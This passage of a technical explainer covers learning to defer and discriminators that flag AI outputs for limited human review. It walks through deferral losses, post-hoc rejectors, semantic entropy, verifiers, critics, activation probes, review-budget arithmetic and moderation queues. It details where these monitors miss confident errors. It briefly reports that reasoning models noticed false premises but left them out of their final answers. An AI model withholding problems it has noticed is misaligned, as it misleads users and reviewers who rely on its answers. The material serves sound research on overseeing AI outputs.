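Mozannar and colleagues proved that this loss is realizable consistent for linear models and many neural networks. They also built artificial data on which a perfect linear pair existed, and the new loss brought the error close to zero, which none of the earlier methods did. On noisier data, where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, the new loss reached 17.8%, the best earlier method 21.4%, and a slow exact search 11.2%. On each real dataset, the new loss did only about as well as the best earlier method. A classifier trained with this loss may also learn only what people cannot do and be very bad at the rest, which matters when reviewers are unavailable. Mozannar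 and colleagues therefore add an optional term that trains the classifier on every case, but with this term the loss is no longer guaranteed to be realizable consistent.

The same paper has a discouraging result about *halfspaces*, a simple kind of classifier that adds up the features of a case with fixed weights and answers "yes" if the total is above a cut-off. If a perfect halfspace exists for the training data, a computer can find it quickly when there is no deferral. Deferral requires finding two halfspaces together, one for the classifier and one for the rejector. Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair with an error rate of 49%, barely better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, which most computer scientists believe.

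The reason is easier to see with a human who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the classifier answers "yes" *and* the rejector keeps the case. To learn the classifier and rejector together, an algorithm has to find the overlap of two halfspaces, which computer scientists already knew to be hard.

The hardness result is consistent with the guarantee for the new loss, because the guarantee describes the lowest point of the loss, and the hardness result means that finding this point can take impossibly long. The hardness result applies to the worst case, and in the linear experiments ordinary training reached zero error on the training data. For an operator, it means only that a failed training run doesn't prove that no good division of labour exists.

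Mozannar and colleagues left open whether their loss was also Bayes consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that it is. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), by the same researchers, gives losses with both properties for systems that choose among several experts, including systems whose model is already trained and stays fixed. With a fixed model and more than two experts, the proof needs further assumptions.

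### Rejectors for a model that is already trained

Consistency concerns who should get the case. An operator may also want to know how likely the reviewer is to be right, which Mozannar and Sontag's loss does not estimate well. In the example above, a human who was right 95% of the time got a "defer" share of 49%. Dividing that share by the remaining 51% recovers the 95%, but only if training has found the exact optimum. If the network gives a share of 60% instead, the same division gives a 150% chance of being right.

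Verma and Nalisnick proposed a *one-vs-all* loss in 2022 to fix this. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label ("is it a cat?", "is it a horse?") and one more for whether the human will be right. Each prediction has its own probability, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that both losses work badly when reviews have a cost. That cost affects how the network learns the labels, as well as when it defers, and gives every wrong label some weight. Suppose a task has 100 labels and a review cost of 0.1, and in one case the correct label is certain and the human is wrong. Under the version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss that Narasimhan and colleagues analysed, the ideal share for the correct label is only 10%, against 0.9% for each wrong one. The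 correct label still ranks first, but a network trained on limited data can easily confuse it with the others. Mozannar and Sontag's original version avoids this problem only on cases the human gets right.

Their remedy is to train the model first, freeze it, and then fit only the rejector. Researchers call this *post-hoc* or *two-stage* deferral. Narasimhan and colleagues give two ways to do it:

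- **Correct the threshold.** Estimate the model's chance of error and the human's, then apply the rule e > h + c directly. If the review cost changes, the operator only has to change c. The extra cost compared with the ideal rule is small if both estimates are accurate on average.
- **Train a rejector.** Fit a yes-or-no classifier to past cases. A case the model got wrong counts towards deferring with weight 1. Every case counts towards keeping with weight c, plus 1 if the human got it wrong. The ideal output is e ÷ (e + h + c), and the system defers when this is above one half. Case A from the table gets 0.30 ÷ 0.65 = 0.46 and stays with the model. Case B gets 0.20 ÷ 0.35 = 0.57 and goes to the human.

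In image experiments, these methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, particularly when the system deferred only a few cases. That is encouraging for output filters, which usually have small review budgets. However, the "experts" in these experiments were specialist neural networks, not people.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, focus on fixed models because retraining a modern model can be too expensive. They state that, for any fixed model and any measure of loss, the ideal rule is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least a set amount c. Their method makes two weighted versions of the data, one emphasising cases the model does well on and the other emphasising cases the expert does well on. A classifier then learns to tell the two versions apart, and the system defers if a new case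 looks more like the expert's version.

They compared several post-hoc methods on photographs and medical images, with neural networks, usually larger ones, as the experts. On clean data, a plain threshold on the model's confidence did about as well as any other method. Differences appeared when they corrupted the training data or made the expert a specialist. With a specialist expert on one set of medical images, the confidence threshold did extremely badly. Another method predicts, for each case, whether the model is right and the expert wrong or the other way round. It did very well in some settings and failed badly in one. Soen and colleagues' method was first or second in most of the difficult settings. An operator would have to test the methods on their own cases to know which works best there.

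Their guarantees also hold for only one review cost at a time. They don't cover an operator who moves the threshold to fit the number of reviewers on duty, although the method still worked well when Soen and colleagues did this.

### From answering to reviewing

In all the experiments so far, the human answers the question from scratch. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes standard deferral as a choice in which either the model or the human gives the answer. Mozannar and colleagues had a reason to prefer this arrangement, citing evidence that people who see an AI's answer rely on it too much when it is wrong. Someone who reviews AI outputs, by contrast, sees the AI's answer from the start.

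The ideal rule can be adapted. Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a reviewer corrects it if it is wrong, and b the chance that a reviewer spoils it if it is right. On average, a review removes e × q errors and adds (1 − e) × b new ones. It is therefore worth its cost when

e × q − (1 − e) × b > c

This is Soen and colleagues' rule with the reviewed output in place of the expert's answer. Because their rule allows any measure of loss, it still applies when the output is a page of text instead of one of ten labels.

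The reversal from cases A and B can happen here too. Suppose reviewers never spoil a correct output, and a review is worthwhile only if it removes more than 0.1 errors on average. One output is a long derivation with a 30% chance of being wrong, and reviewers find only 20% of such mistakes. Reviewing it removes 0.06 errors on average, too few to justify the review. Another output has a 15% chance of containing a wrong date, and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Reviewing it removes 0.135 errors on average, so this is the output to send for review. When errors are rare, reviews can add more errors than they remove. If 2% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers fix 80% of those but spoil 3% of the correct ones, each review removes 0.016 errors on average and adds 0.029.

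A hospital can train an ordinary deferral system on old scans, because its radiologists' past readings show how well they do without a model. No such archive exists for q, which depends on what the generator's mistakes look like. A new generator may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot, and then the operator has to measure q again. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) comes closest to output review, because it adds the option of having the human decide with the AI's guidance. It also compares several small post-hoc rejectors based on decision trees or neural networks.

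#### Scarce records of human decisions

Mozannar and colleagues point out that data for learning to defer is expensive because each case needs both a human decision and the true answer. These have to come from different people. In their X-ray example, the true answer could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the human decision comes from one radiologist outside that group. For an output filter, an ordinary reviewer has to judge the output, and someone else has to establish whether it was wrong. The reviewer's acceptance can't be used as the true answer, because every reviewer would then appear to make no mistakes.

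These records build up slowly when errors are rare. In the running example, 3% of outputs are wrong, so an operator would need about 3,300 randomly chosen reviews to see how reviewers handle 100 wrong outputs. About 280 reviews of flagged outputs would include the same number of errors, but only of the kinds the discriminator flags, and reviewers may do better or worse on other kinds.

Such systems can be trained with fewer records of human decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to err in similar ways. Mozannar and Sontag tried filling in missing records. They had human decisions, drawn from real annotators' answers, for 5,000 photographs and only the true labels for another 50,000. They trained a small model on the 5,000 to predict when people err, then used its predictions for the rest. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time,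 compared with 95.2% for an average annotator and 95.1% for the system that compared separate confidence scores. Many companies could collect 5,000 records, but far fewer could handle the reviews, because this system still handed over 48% of the photographs.

Much of the evidence also comes from simulated experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) starts from real annotations of photographs, then adds noise so that each "expert" is knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. Real reviewers' strengths are probably less sharply divided, which would reduce the benefit of using a rejector. Real reviewers also get tired, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) notes that most methods assume a person's reliability never changes.

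An operator with no such records can assume that q is the same for every output and that reviewers never spoil a correct one. The rule then becomes e > c ÷ q. With a review cost of 0.1 and reviewers who fix 80% of errors, the operator should flag every output with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. This is Chow's rule with a slightly higher threshold, so selective prediction is a sensible starting point. Modelling the reviewers is worthwhile only once the records show that they do much better on some kinds of output than on others.

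#### A generator that stays fixed

The operator of a filter usually can't retrain the generator, and may only be renting access to it, so the joint losses can't be used in their original form. Those losses require a fixed list of possible answers, an extra "defer" output inside the network, and a classifier that can adapt to the human. Their consistency guarantees don't apply either, since these describe a classifier and rejector trained together.

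Mozannar and Sontag's joint training beat separately trained models by 6.4 points on average in a toy problem with linear models, where the classifier could fit only one of two groups of cases. With a neural network on CIFAR-10, the advantage was between half a point and one point. Large language models are far more flexible than either of these models, so an operator probably loses little by training separately.

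A fixed generator also makes the rejector easier to find. The hardness result applies when an algorithm has to find two halfspaces at once. If the model is fixed and a perfect linear rejector exists, finding it is an ordinary classification problem of separating the cases where only the model is wrong from those where only the human is wrong. But a perfect rejector is less likely to exist, because the model can't adapt to make one possible.

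Post-hoc rejectors need the least adjustment, because they take the generator's outputs as given and the human's error can be defined as the error that remains after review. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves guarantees for the simpler case in which the model is fixed and a handover has a set penalty. But a rejector may still have trouble with rare errors. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes how learning to defer becomes harder when a few experts are the best choice for most cases. A filter is an extreme example of this imbalance, because the generator is right on 97% of outputs in the running example. A rejector that never flags anything would make the correct choice at least 97% of the time but catch no errors.

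A long report may be mostly good but have one bad paragraph, a problem that doesn't arise with photographs. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, built post-hoc rejectors that hand over only part of an output. One kind decides token by token, which requires an expert that can supply the next token on demand, so it suits a second model better than a person. The other hands over everything after a single chosen point. On news summaries and route planning, both gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than handing over whole outputs. A person could work with the second kind, taking over a draft at the point where the model starts to go wrong.

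## What a discriminator can recognise in an AI output

Selective prediction and learning to defer both start from an estimate of how likely an output is to be wrong. An image classifier provides this estimate because it gives every label a probability. A language model gives a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that it writes. These probabilities are a poor substitute because a true sentence can have a dozen equally good wordings, each of them improbable. Operators therefore need another score, and the main kinds of discriminator differ in their inputs and training data.

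| Discriminator | What it sees | What it learns from | Extra work per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Several fresh answers to the same question | Nothing | Several more answers |
| Token probabilities | How probable each token was | Nothing | Almost none |
| Stated probability of being right | The question and the answer | Nothing, or a few examples in the prompt | One more run of the model |
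| Verifier or reward model | The question and the answer, or each step of it | Answers with right-or-wrong labels, or people's ratings | One more run, longer if it reasons first |
| Critic | The question and the answer, sometimes with tools | People's ratings of critiques, or whether a critique led to a fix | A written critique |
| Probe | The generator's internal activations | Answers with right-or-wrong labels | Almost none |

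Researchers mostly compare these scores by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a score indicating more doubt than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

### Signals from the generator itself

An operator can ask the generator the same question ten times and see how often the answers agree. If the answers are numbers, the operator can just count the matches. For free text, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) first groups answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the score is the sum of −p log p over all groups, where p is a group's share of the answers. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, and a seven-to-three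 split scores 0.61. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

A method that takes less computation is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct, as Gulati and Wunder did, and measure the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False", known as P(True). Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, the AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

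Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors. A model that has learned a common misconception will give the same wrong answer ten times, so the semantic entropy of those answers will be zero.

That exception now looks very large. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested seven datasets with four models, the newest being GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into a single group for between 39% and 99% of the questions that led to false answers. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, which is not far from guessing.

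The grouping is probably part of the problem. Pawar and colleagues group answers by a numerical measure of text similarity, which can treat two answers as equivalent when they differ by one digit. A variant that keeps the degrees of similarity reached 0.75 on summaries of financial texts, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Token probabilities also help detect some of the repeated errors. But of the wrong answers whose samples all fell in one group, 21% to 56% had less token uncertainty than the typical correct answer, so neither grouping nor token uncertainty would flag them.

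### Discriminators that learn from examples

A *verifier* judges whether an answer is right. It can be an ordinary language model with a prompt, or one trained on answers labelled right or wrong. A *reward model* learns to predict how people would rate an answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, but *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it estimates only whether the step could lead to the right final answer. An unjustified step can therefore score well, which matters a lot when the output is a proof.

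Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems, then tested 29 models as checkers. One large process reward model scored 37.3 at finding the first error, down from 78.3 on an older benchmark. GPT-5, the best checker, averaged 86.5% across correct and wrong steps, but only 70.6% when it had to name the first error or confirm that there was none. The weak checkers accepted nearly every step. Judging from its averages, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

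A *critic* writes out the faults it finds, which gives the reviewer somewhere to look. OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early example for computer code, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe its training:

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describe each bug.
2. They compare several critiques of the altered code.
3. A reward model learns to predict their rankings.
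4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The contractors know from the invented bugs what a good critique should have found. Without these bugs, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were worse. However, the bugs people insert differ from the ones models make. Even so, on code with natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

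In a test closer to output filtering, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater confirmed a serious one in 24% of cases. Second raters who worked without critiques marked down 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The critic seems to have picked out bad answers well, but its critiques also helped the second raters who saw them, so the fourfold difference reflects both better selection and better reviewing.

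*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic without human ratings of its critiques, by rewarding it when its feedback leads a fixed generator to correct its program. OpenAI's later code reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), can read the whole codebase and run the code. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

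A *probe*, like the one Gulati and Wunder trained, is a small classifier that takes the generator's internal activations as input. It could in principle detect signs of an error that don't appear in the text. Probes require access to the activations, so an operator can't use them on a model rented through an ordinary interface.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

People usually argue that a discriminator should notice mistakes an equally capable generator has just made because checking is easier than solving. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes.

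Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, turned this into a measurement. A model wrote two answers to each question, and they compared three ways of picking one:

- **Generation:** take an answer at random.
- **Discrimination:** take the answer that the model itself scores as less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers, have a person judge how serious each valid criticism is, and take the answer with the milder fault. On artificial tasks, a program replaced the person.

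Discrimination and critique both beat generation, except on tasks the model could not do at all. This supports the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. But on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, critique did worse than discrimination, so the models could identify some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them. On summaries, this gap was about the same for all five models, from the weakest to the strongest. Critique did better than discrimination on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions.

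For an output filter, the gap would mean flags that come without a usable explanation. The gap may also overstate the discriminator's ability to find flaws. Saunders and colleagues note that a discriminator may recognise a careless author's writing style without finding any flaw. Their discriminator also chose between two answers to the same question, whereas a filter ranks answers to different questions and can do fairly well just by recognising hard questions.

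Newer models still don't always mention faults they notice. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven reasoning models requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a false premise. When a model's reasoning identified the false premise, its final answer didn't mention it in 27% of cases. A discriminator that reads only final answers would miss the reasoning that identified the problem.

#### Newer measurements by task and model

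*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers and as verifiers. It measured the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. This equals the base rate of errors minus the residual error rate, so the filter in the running example would score 3% − 1.3% = 1.7 percentage points.

The gains were largest on Sudoku, logic and mathematics. They were smaller on general knowledge and science questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other model families, partly because a verifier tends to accept wrong answers that resemble its own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while writing.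 Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from one such family, Qwen3, and in 1–2% of answers from two older families. If these models do check as they write, the errors that remain are ones their own checking has already missed.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was better at recognising the scores of basketball games from around 2013 than at recalling them. When asked for a score, it was right 50% of the time. When given a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. More reasoning did not close the gap. This does not necessarily contradict the result on knowledge, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A generator's own mistakes were plausible enough for it to produce, so they are probably harder for it to reject.

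Davidson and colleagues also taught smaller models a set of invented facts, then taught them changed versions. The models gave the new answer when asked a question, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the old and the new one. A discriminator that behaved this way would accept outdated answers.

How well a model recognises a correct answer also depends on whether it sees alternatives. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that picking the right answer from a list was much easier for models than answering without one, while judging a single proposed answer was almost as hard as answering. A discriminator used as a filter usually has only one output to judge, so it has the harder task.

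Trębacz and colleagues found that their AI code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to generate the code. It caught fewer of them in code by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, than in code by people. An earlier AI reviewer had raised all the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so recall over all bugs could be much lower.

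### Confident errors on financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how many errors a discriminator sends to reviewers. Its main dataset has about 6,100 questions on extracts from company filings, such as how much an item changed from one year to the next. Three small open models generated the answers, and a program marked each one against the known result, allowing a 2% difference. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 30% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 40% and Gemma-2-9B on 32%.

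The probe takes the activations two-thirds of the way through the network and averages them over the answer's tokens. A logistic regression then learns to estimate, from a weighted sum of these averages, the probability that the answer is wrong. Wang tested the probe only on filings it had not been trained on, and compared it mainly with P(True) and with a classifier that combined P(True) with three token-probability scores.

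The table gives the share of all wrong answers that reviewers would see if they checked the most doubtful 10%, 20% or 30% of answers. The last column gives the highest share that any ranking could achieve, which follows from the error rates.

| Generator | Share reviewed | P(True) | Combined output signals | Probe | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% |
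| | 20% | 37% | 38% | 45% | 66% |
| | 30% | 50% | 51% | 58% | almost 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 21% | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| | 30% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 18% | 21% | 26% | 31% |
| | 20% | 32% | 38% | 44% | 63% |
| | 30% | 44% | 53% | 58% | 94% |

At a 20% budget, the probe caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than P(True) for Qwen3-8B and 12.0 points more for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it only matched the combined output signals. These are useful gains, but the probe still missed more than half of the errors for every model (55% for Qwen3-8B, 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 56% for Gemma-2-9B).

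The review budget explains much of the 55% miss rate. Qwen3-8B gets 30% of questions wrong, so reviewing only 20% of its answers must miss at least 34% of the errors. Imperfect ranking accounts for the other 21 percentage points. Out of 1,000 answers, reviewers would see about 135 wrong ones among the 200 they checked, and about 165 would remain among the other 800. The error rate among the unreviewed answers would be 21%, compared with 30% without a filter.

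The title refers to wrong answers that the generator repeated in all eight extra attempts at a question. They made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B. At a 20% budget, P(True) caught 7% to 23% of these errors, and the probe caught 26% to 40%. Activations therefore carry information about confident errors that the output signals lack, though the probe still missed most of them.

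It is less clear what the probe recognises. Much of the signal seems to come from questions that the model tends to get wrong, because a second probe caught 38% of Qwen3-8B's errors at the 20% budget by reading the activations at the end of the question, before the generator had written anything. Recognising such questions is useful for ranking outputs, but it doesn't show the reviewer where the mistake is. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights and still got an AUROC of 0.63 from surface features of the text, which makes the real probe's 0.79 look less impressive.

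The probe also had to be retrained for each kind of question. When Wang trained it on one financial dataset and used it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output signals already available. Even a probe trained on the second dataset did no better there than the combined output signals. These results come from small models and numerical answers, so they provide little evidence about long reports or the strongest systems.

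Agreement among the eight extra answers did better than the probe for Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 0.82 against 0.76) but much worse for Qwen3-8B (0.65 against 0.79). Wang leaves agreement out of the review policies because of the extra computation it requires. Where each review takes a person several minutes, eight more answers from a small model may be worth generating, so operators should probably test agreement too.

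### Why a good AUROC can go with poor recall

In the running example, the 500 reviews could cover all 300 errors if the discriminator ranked them high enough. Even so, AUROC, like the area under the risk–coverage curve, is a poor guide to how many errors the reviewers will see. For example, two scores might each mark every output as either doubtful or fine. Reviewers then check 500 of the doubtful outputs at random or, if there are fewer than 500, all of them plus enough others to reach 500.

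| | Wrong outputs marked doubtful | Correct outputs marked doubtful | AUROC | Wrong outputs among the 500 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 264 of 300 (88%) | 1,940 of 9,700 (20%) | 0.84 | about 60 |
| Score B | 210 of 300 (70%) | 194 of 9,700 (2%) | 0.84 | about 211 |

For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong outputs marked doubtful and the share of correct outputs marked fine. Score A's AUROC is (88% + 80%) ÷ 2 and Score B's is (70% + 98%) ÷ 2, so both are 0.84. Yet recall is 20% with Score A and 70% with Score B. Score A has the rates that GPT-5.4 reached on the basketball scores.

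The same thing happens with finer scores. Suppose an error ranks as more doubtful than 90% of the correct outputs. This placement contributes to a high AUROC, which is based on how many correct outputs each error outranks. But the other 970 correct outputs still rank above the error, and reviewers stop at 500, so they never see it. When errors are rare, the number of correct outputs near the top of the ranking matters most, but AUROC gives that part of the ranking no special weight.

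Prompted language models can wrongly flag a large share of correct outputs. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) tests the detection of bugs in programs that run on many processors at once. Claude with a generic prompt detected 97.7% of the bugs but also flagged 54.8% of the safe programs. At those rates, it would flag about 5,600 of the 10,000 outputs in the running example. A random sample of 500 flagged outputs would contain about 26 errors, compared with 15 in a random sample of 500 from all outputs.

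Reporting how many errors a score catches at a fixed rate of false alarms is more informative, and Pawar and colleagues do this for rates from 1% to 15%. In the running example, a 5% rate means reviewing 485 correct outputs, which would nearly fill the review budget, so only the low end of that range matters. On some datasets, the best method changed with the rate. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% caught many more false answers about finance and law, but hardly any more errors in the financial summaries, because the models had swapped similar names or nearby figures there and wrote the wrong versions as confidently as the correct ones.

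## Spending a fixed number of reviews

Under a fixed budget, whether an output gets reviewed depends on how it ranks against the others. An output with a 20% chance of being wrong gets a review on a day when most of the others look safe, but not on a day when 500 others look worse. So the second premise, that wrong outputs rank high enough for someone to see them, depends on the day's other outputs as well as on the discriminator.

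### The floor set by capacity

Call the number of reviews B and the number of wrong outputs W. If W is larger than B, reviewers can see at most B of the W errors, so the escape rate can't fall below

1 − B/W

even with a perfect ranking. The floor is zero in the running example, with 300 errors and 500 reviews. If the generator made 1,000 errors instead, at least half would escape.

An escape rate therefore means little without its floor, and the same goes for recall. Gulati and Wunder had a probe pick the most doubtful 5% of answers to mathematics problems:

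| Generator and problem set | Wrong answers | Highest possible recall | Probe's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition problems | 49.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, school problems | 6.1% | 82% | 48.7% |

Recall was just 10.1% even though nearly every answer the probe picked was wrong, so only more reviews or a better generator would improve it. In the second row, the probe fell much further short of what was possible, and a better discriminator could still catch many more errors.

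The best score can also change with the budget. AUROC doesn't show this because it gives equal weight to recall at every budget from 0% to 100%, as Gulati and Wunder prove. For Qwen2.5 7B on the school problems, the model's own verdict had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858). But at a 5% budget, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the verdict caught 31%. By a 20% budget, there was no clear difference.

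An operator with two scores might split the review budget between them. Wang tried this on the financial questions, spending part of the budget on answers with visibly uncertain outputs and the rest on those the probe ranked as most doubtful. At a 20% budget, the split caught 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe alone, a difference that could be chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 16% of confident errors, compared with 26% for the probe alone, because 80% of the budget went to the visibly uncertain answers.

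### Ranking by what a review would change

When there are more errors than reviews, the operator has to choose which errors reviewers see. As with the long derivation and the wrong date, the most doubtful output isn't always the best choice. Park and colleagues therefore rank outputs by

review value = chance of being wrong × repairability × severity ÷ review cost

The chance of being wrong is the discriminator's score. Repairability is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how clearly the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for how close the correction is to being unique. A number miscopied from a table gets 1 × 1 = 1. A claim that overstates its scope, such as one that applies a result about one group of patients to everybody, gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because the source may show that the claim is too broad but not what should replace it. Severity is 1 for a wrong number,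 2 for an overstated scope and 3 for a wrong conclusion. Review cost is the reviewer's time, which Park and colleagues set to 1 for every answer in their main test.

Take an answer with a 90% chance of overstating its scope and another with a 40% chance of containing a wrong number. Their review values are 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16 and 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.40, so the second goes first. The ideal deferral rule subtracts the cost of a review, whereas this formula divides by it, because with a fixed number of hours the operator wants the most benefit per hour. (Dividing isn't always exactly right, since a long review may not fit into the time that remains.)

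Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers about company reports and scientific claims. Half contained planted errors, and the rest were correct answers in a similar style. With 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, the floor is 1 − 144/360 = 0.600.

| Ranking | Share of wrong answers not reviewed | Share not reviewed or not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Chance of being wrong | 0.605 | 0.881 |
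| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Perfect knowledge of which errors are repairable | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Both realistic rankings filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, so their escape rates are nearly the same and a better discriminator could hardly improve them. But ranking by review value put about 102 repairable errors in the queue, compared with only about 43 when ranking by the chance of being wrong.

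It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to a real review team, because no person reviewed anything in the main test. A program counted an error as repaired if the source data determined the correction, and it never counted an overstated scope or a wrong conclusion as repairable. The ranking favours much the same kinds of error as this outcome measure, so part of the gain is built in. The repairability figures are also assumptions. When Park and colleagues raised both parts of every figure by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 for review value against 0.881). The advantage held up better under random changes of up to 0.3, with review value still ahead in 84% of trials.

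The formula made the queue more productive largely by leaving out errors that were more serious and harder to fix. In one run that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error, reviewers would have seen 56 of the 60 wrong numbers and none of the 60 overstated scopes. Weighted by severity, the share of errors left unreviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668.

That trade seems wrong for many output filters, because a reviewer who can't correct a claim can still block it. Park and colleagues' measure doesn't count that. Where reviewers can reject outputs, "repairability" should probably mean the chance that the reviewer notices the problem, and an overstated scope might then score much higher than 0.09.

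The same point holds for errors the model makes on its own. Gulati and Wunder had Llama 3.1 8B retry some school mathematics problems, taking a majority vote over five new attempts. The model had first got about 229 of 1,308 problems wrong. Retrying every problem corrected 120 of those errors but made 28 correct answers wrong. When the probe chose which 10% of problems to retry, accuracy rose 2.2 percentage points more than when the 10% were chosen at random. This was only 26% of the extra gain from an ideal choice. Many of the wrong answers the probe flagged were to problems the model would get wrong again.

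### Queues that grow during the day

An operator who releases outputs once a day can rank the whole batch before choosing which ones people review, but many systems have to decide whether to send each output to review as it arrives. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social media. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

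Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one, and send those in between to reviewers. If borderline posts suddenly become more common, the queue grows, and harmful posts can stay up while they wait. Reviewers run out of work when borderline posts are rare, while mistakes among the posts removed or kept automatically go unseen.

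Lykouris and Weng's rule instead compares the harm a review is expected to prevent over the time people will be viewing the post with the delay it would cause for later posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A post enters the queue only if the harm, after weighting, is larger than the delay, so the threshold for review rises and falls with the backlog.

The rule also changes which posts are worth reviewing. Suppose one kind of post is always very slightly harmful, and another is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful. The first kind is closer to the borderline on average, but reviewing it wouldn't change the system's decision. Reviewers' time is better used on the second kind, where a review could change the decision.

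Lykouris and Weng prove that their rule's average loss, compared with a benchmark that has the same reviewers, grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. The loss can grow in direct proportion to that time if the AI decides everything or if every post goes to reviewers. They assume that reviewers always recognise a post's true harm.

### Which reviewer gets which case

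A budget of 500 reviews is usually split among several people with different strengths. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe this problem in fraud detection, where analysts may see only about 5% of purchases. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, ordinary learning to defer sends that analyst every case. But the best analyst's hours are limited, so they should take the cases that colleagues would get wrong.

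Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, have time for one case each:

| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

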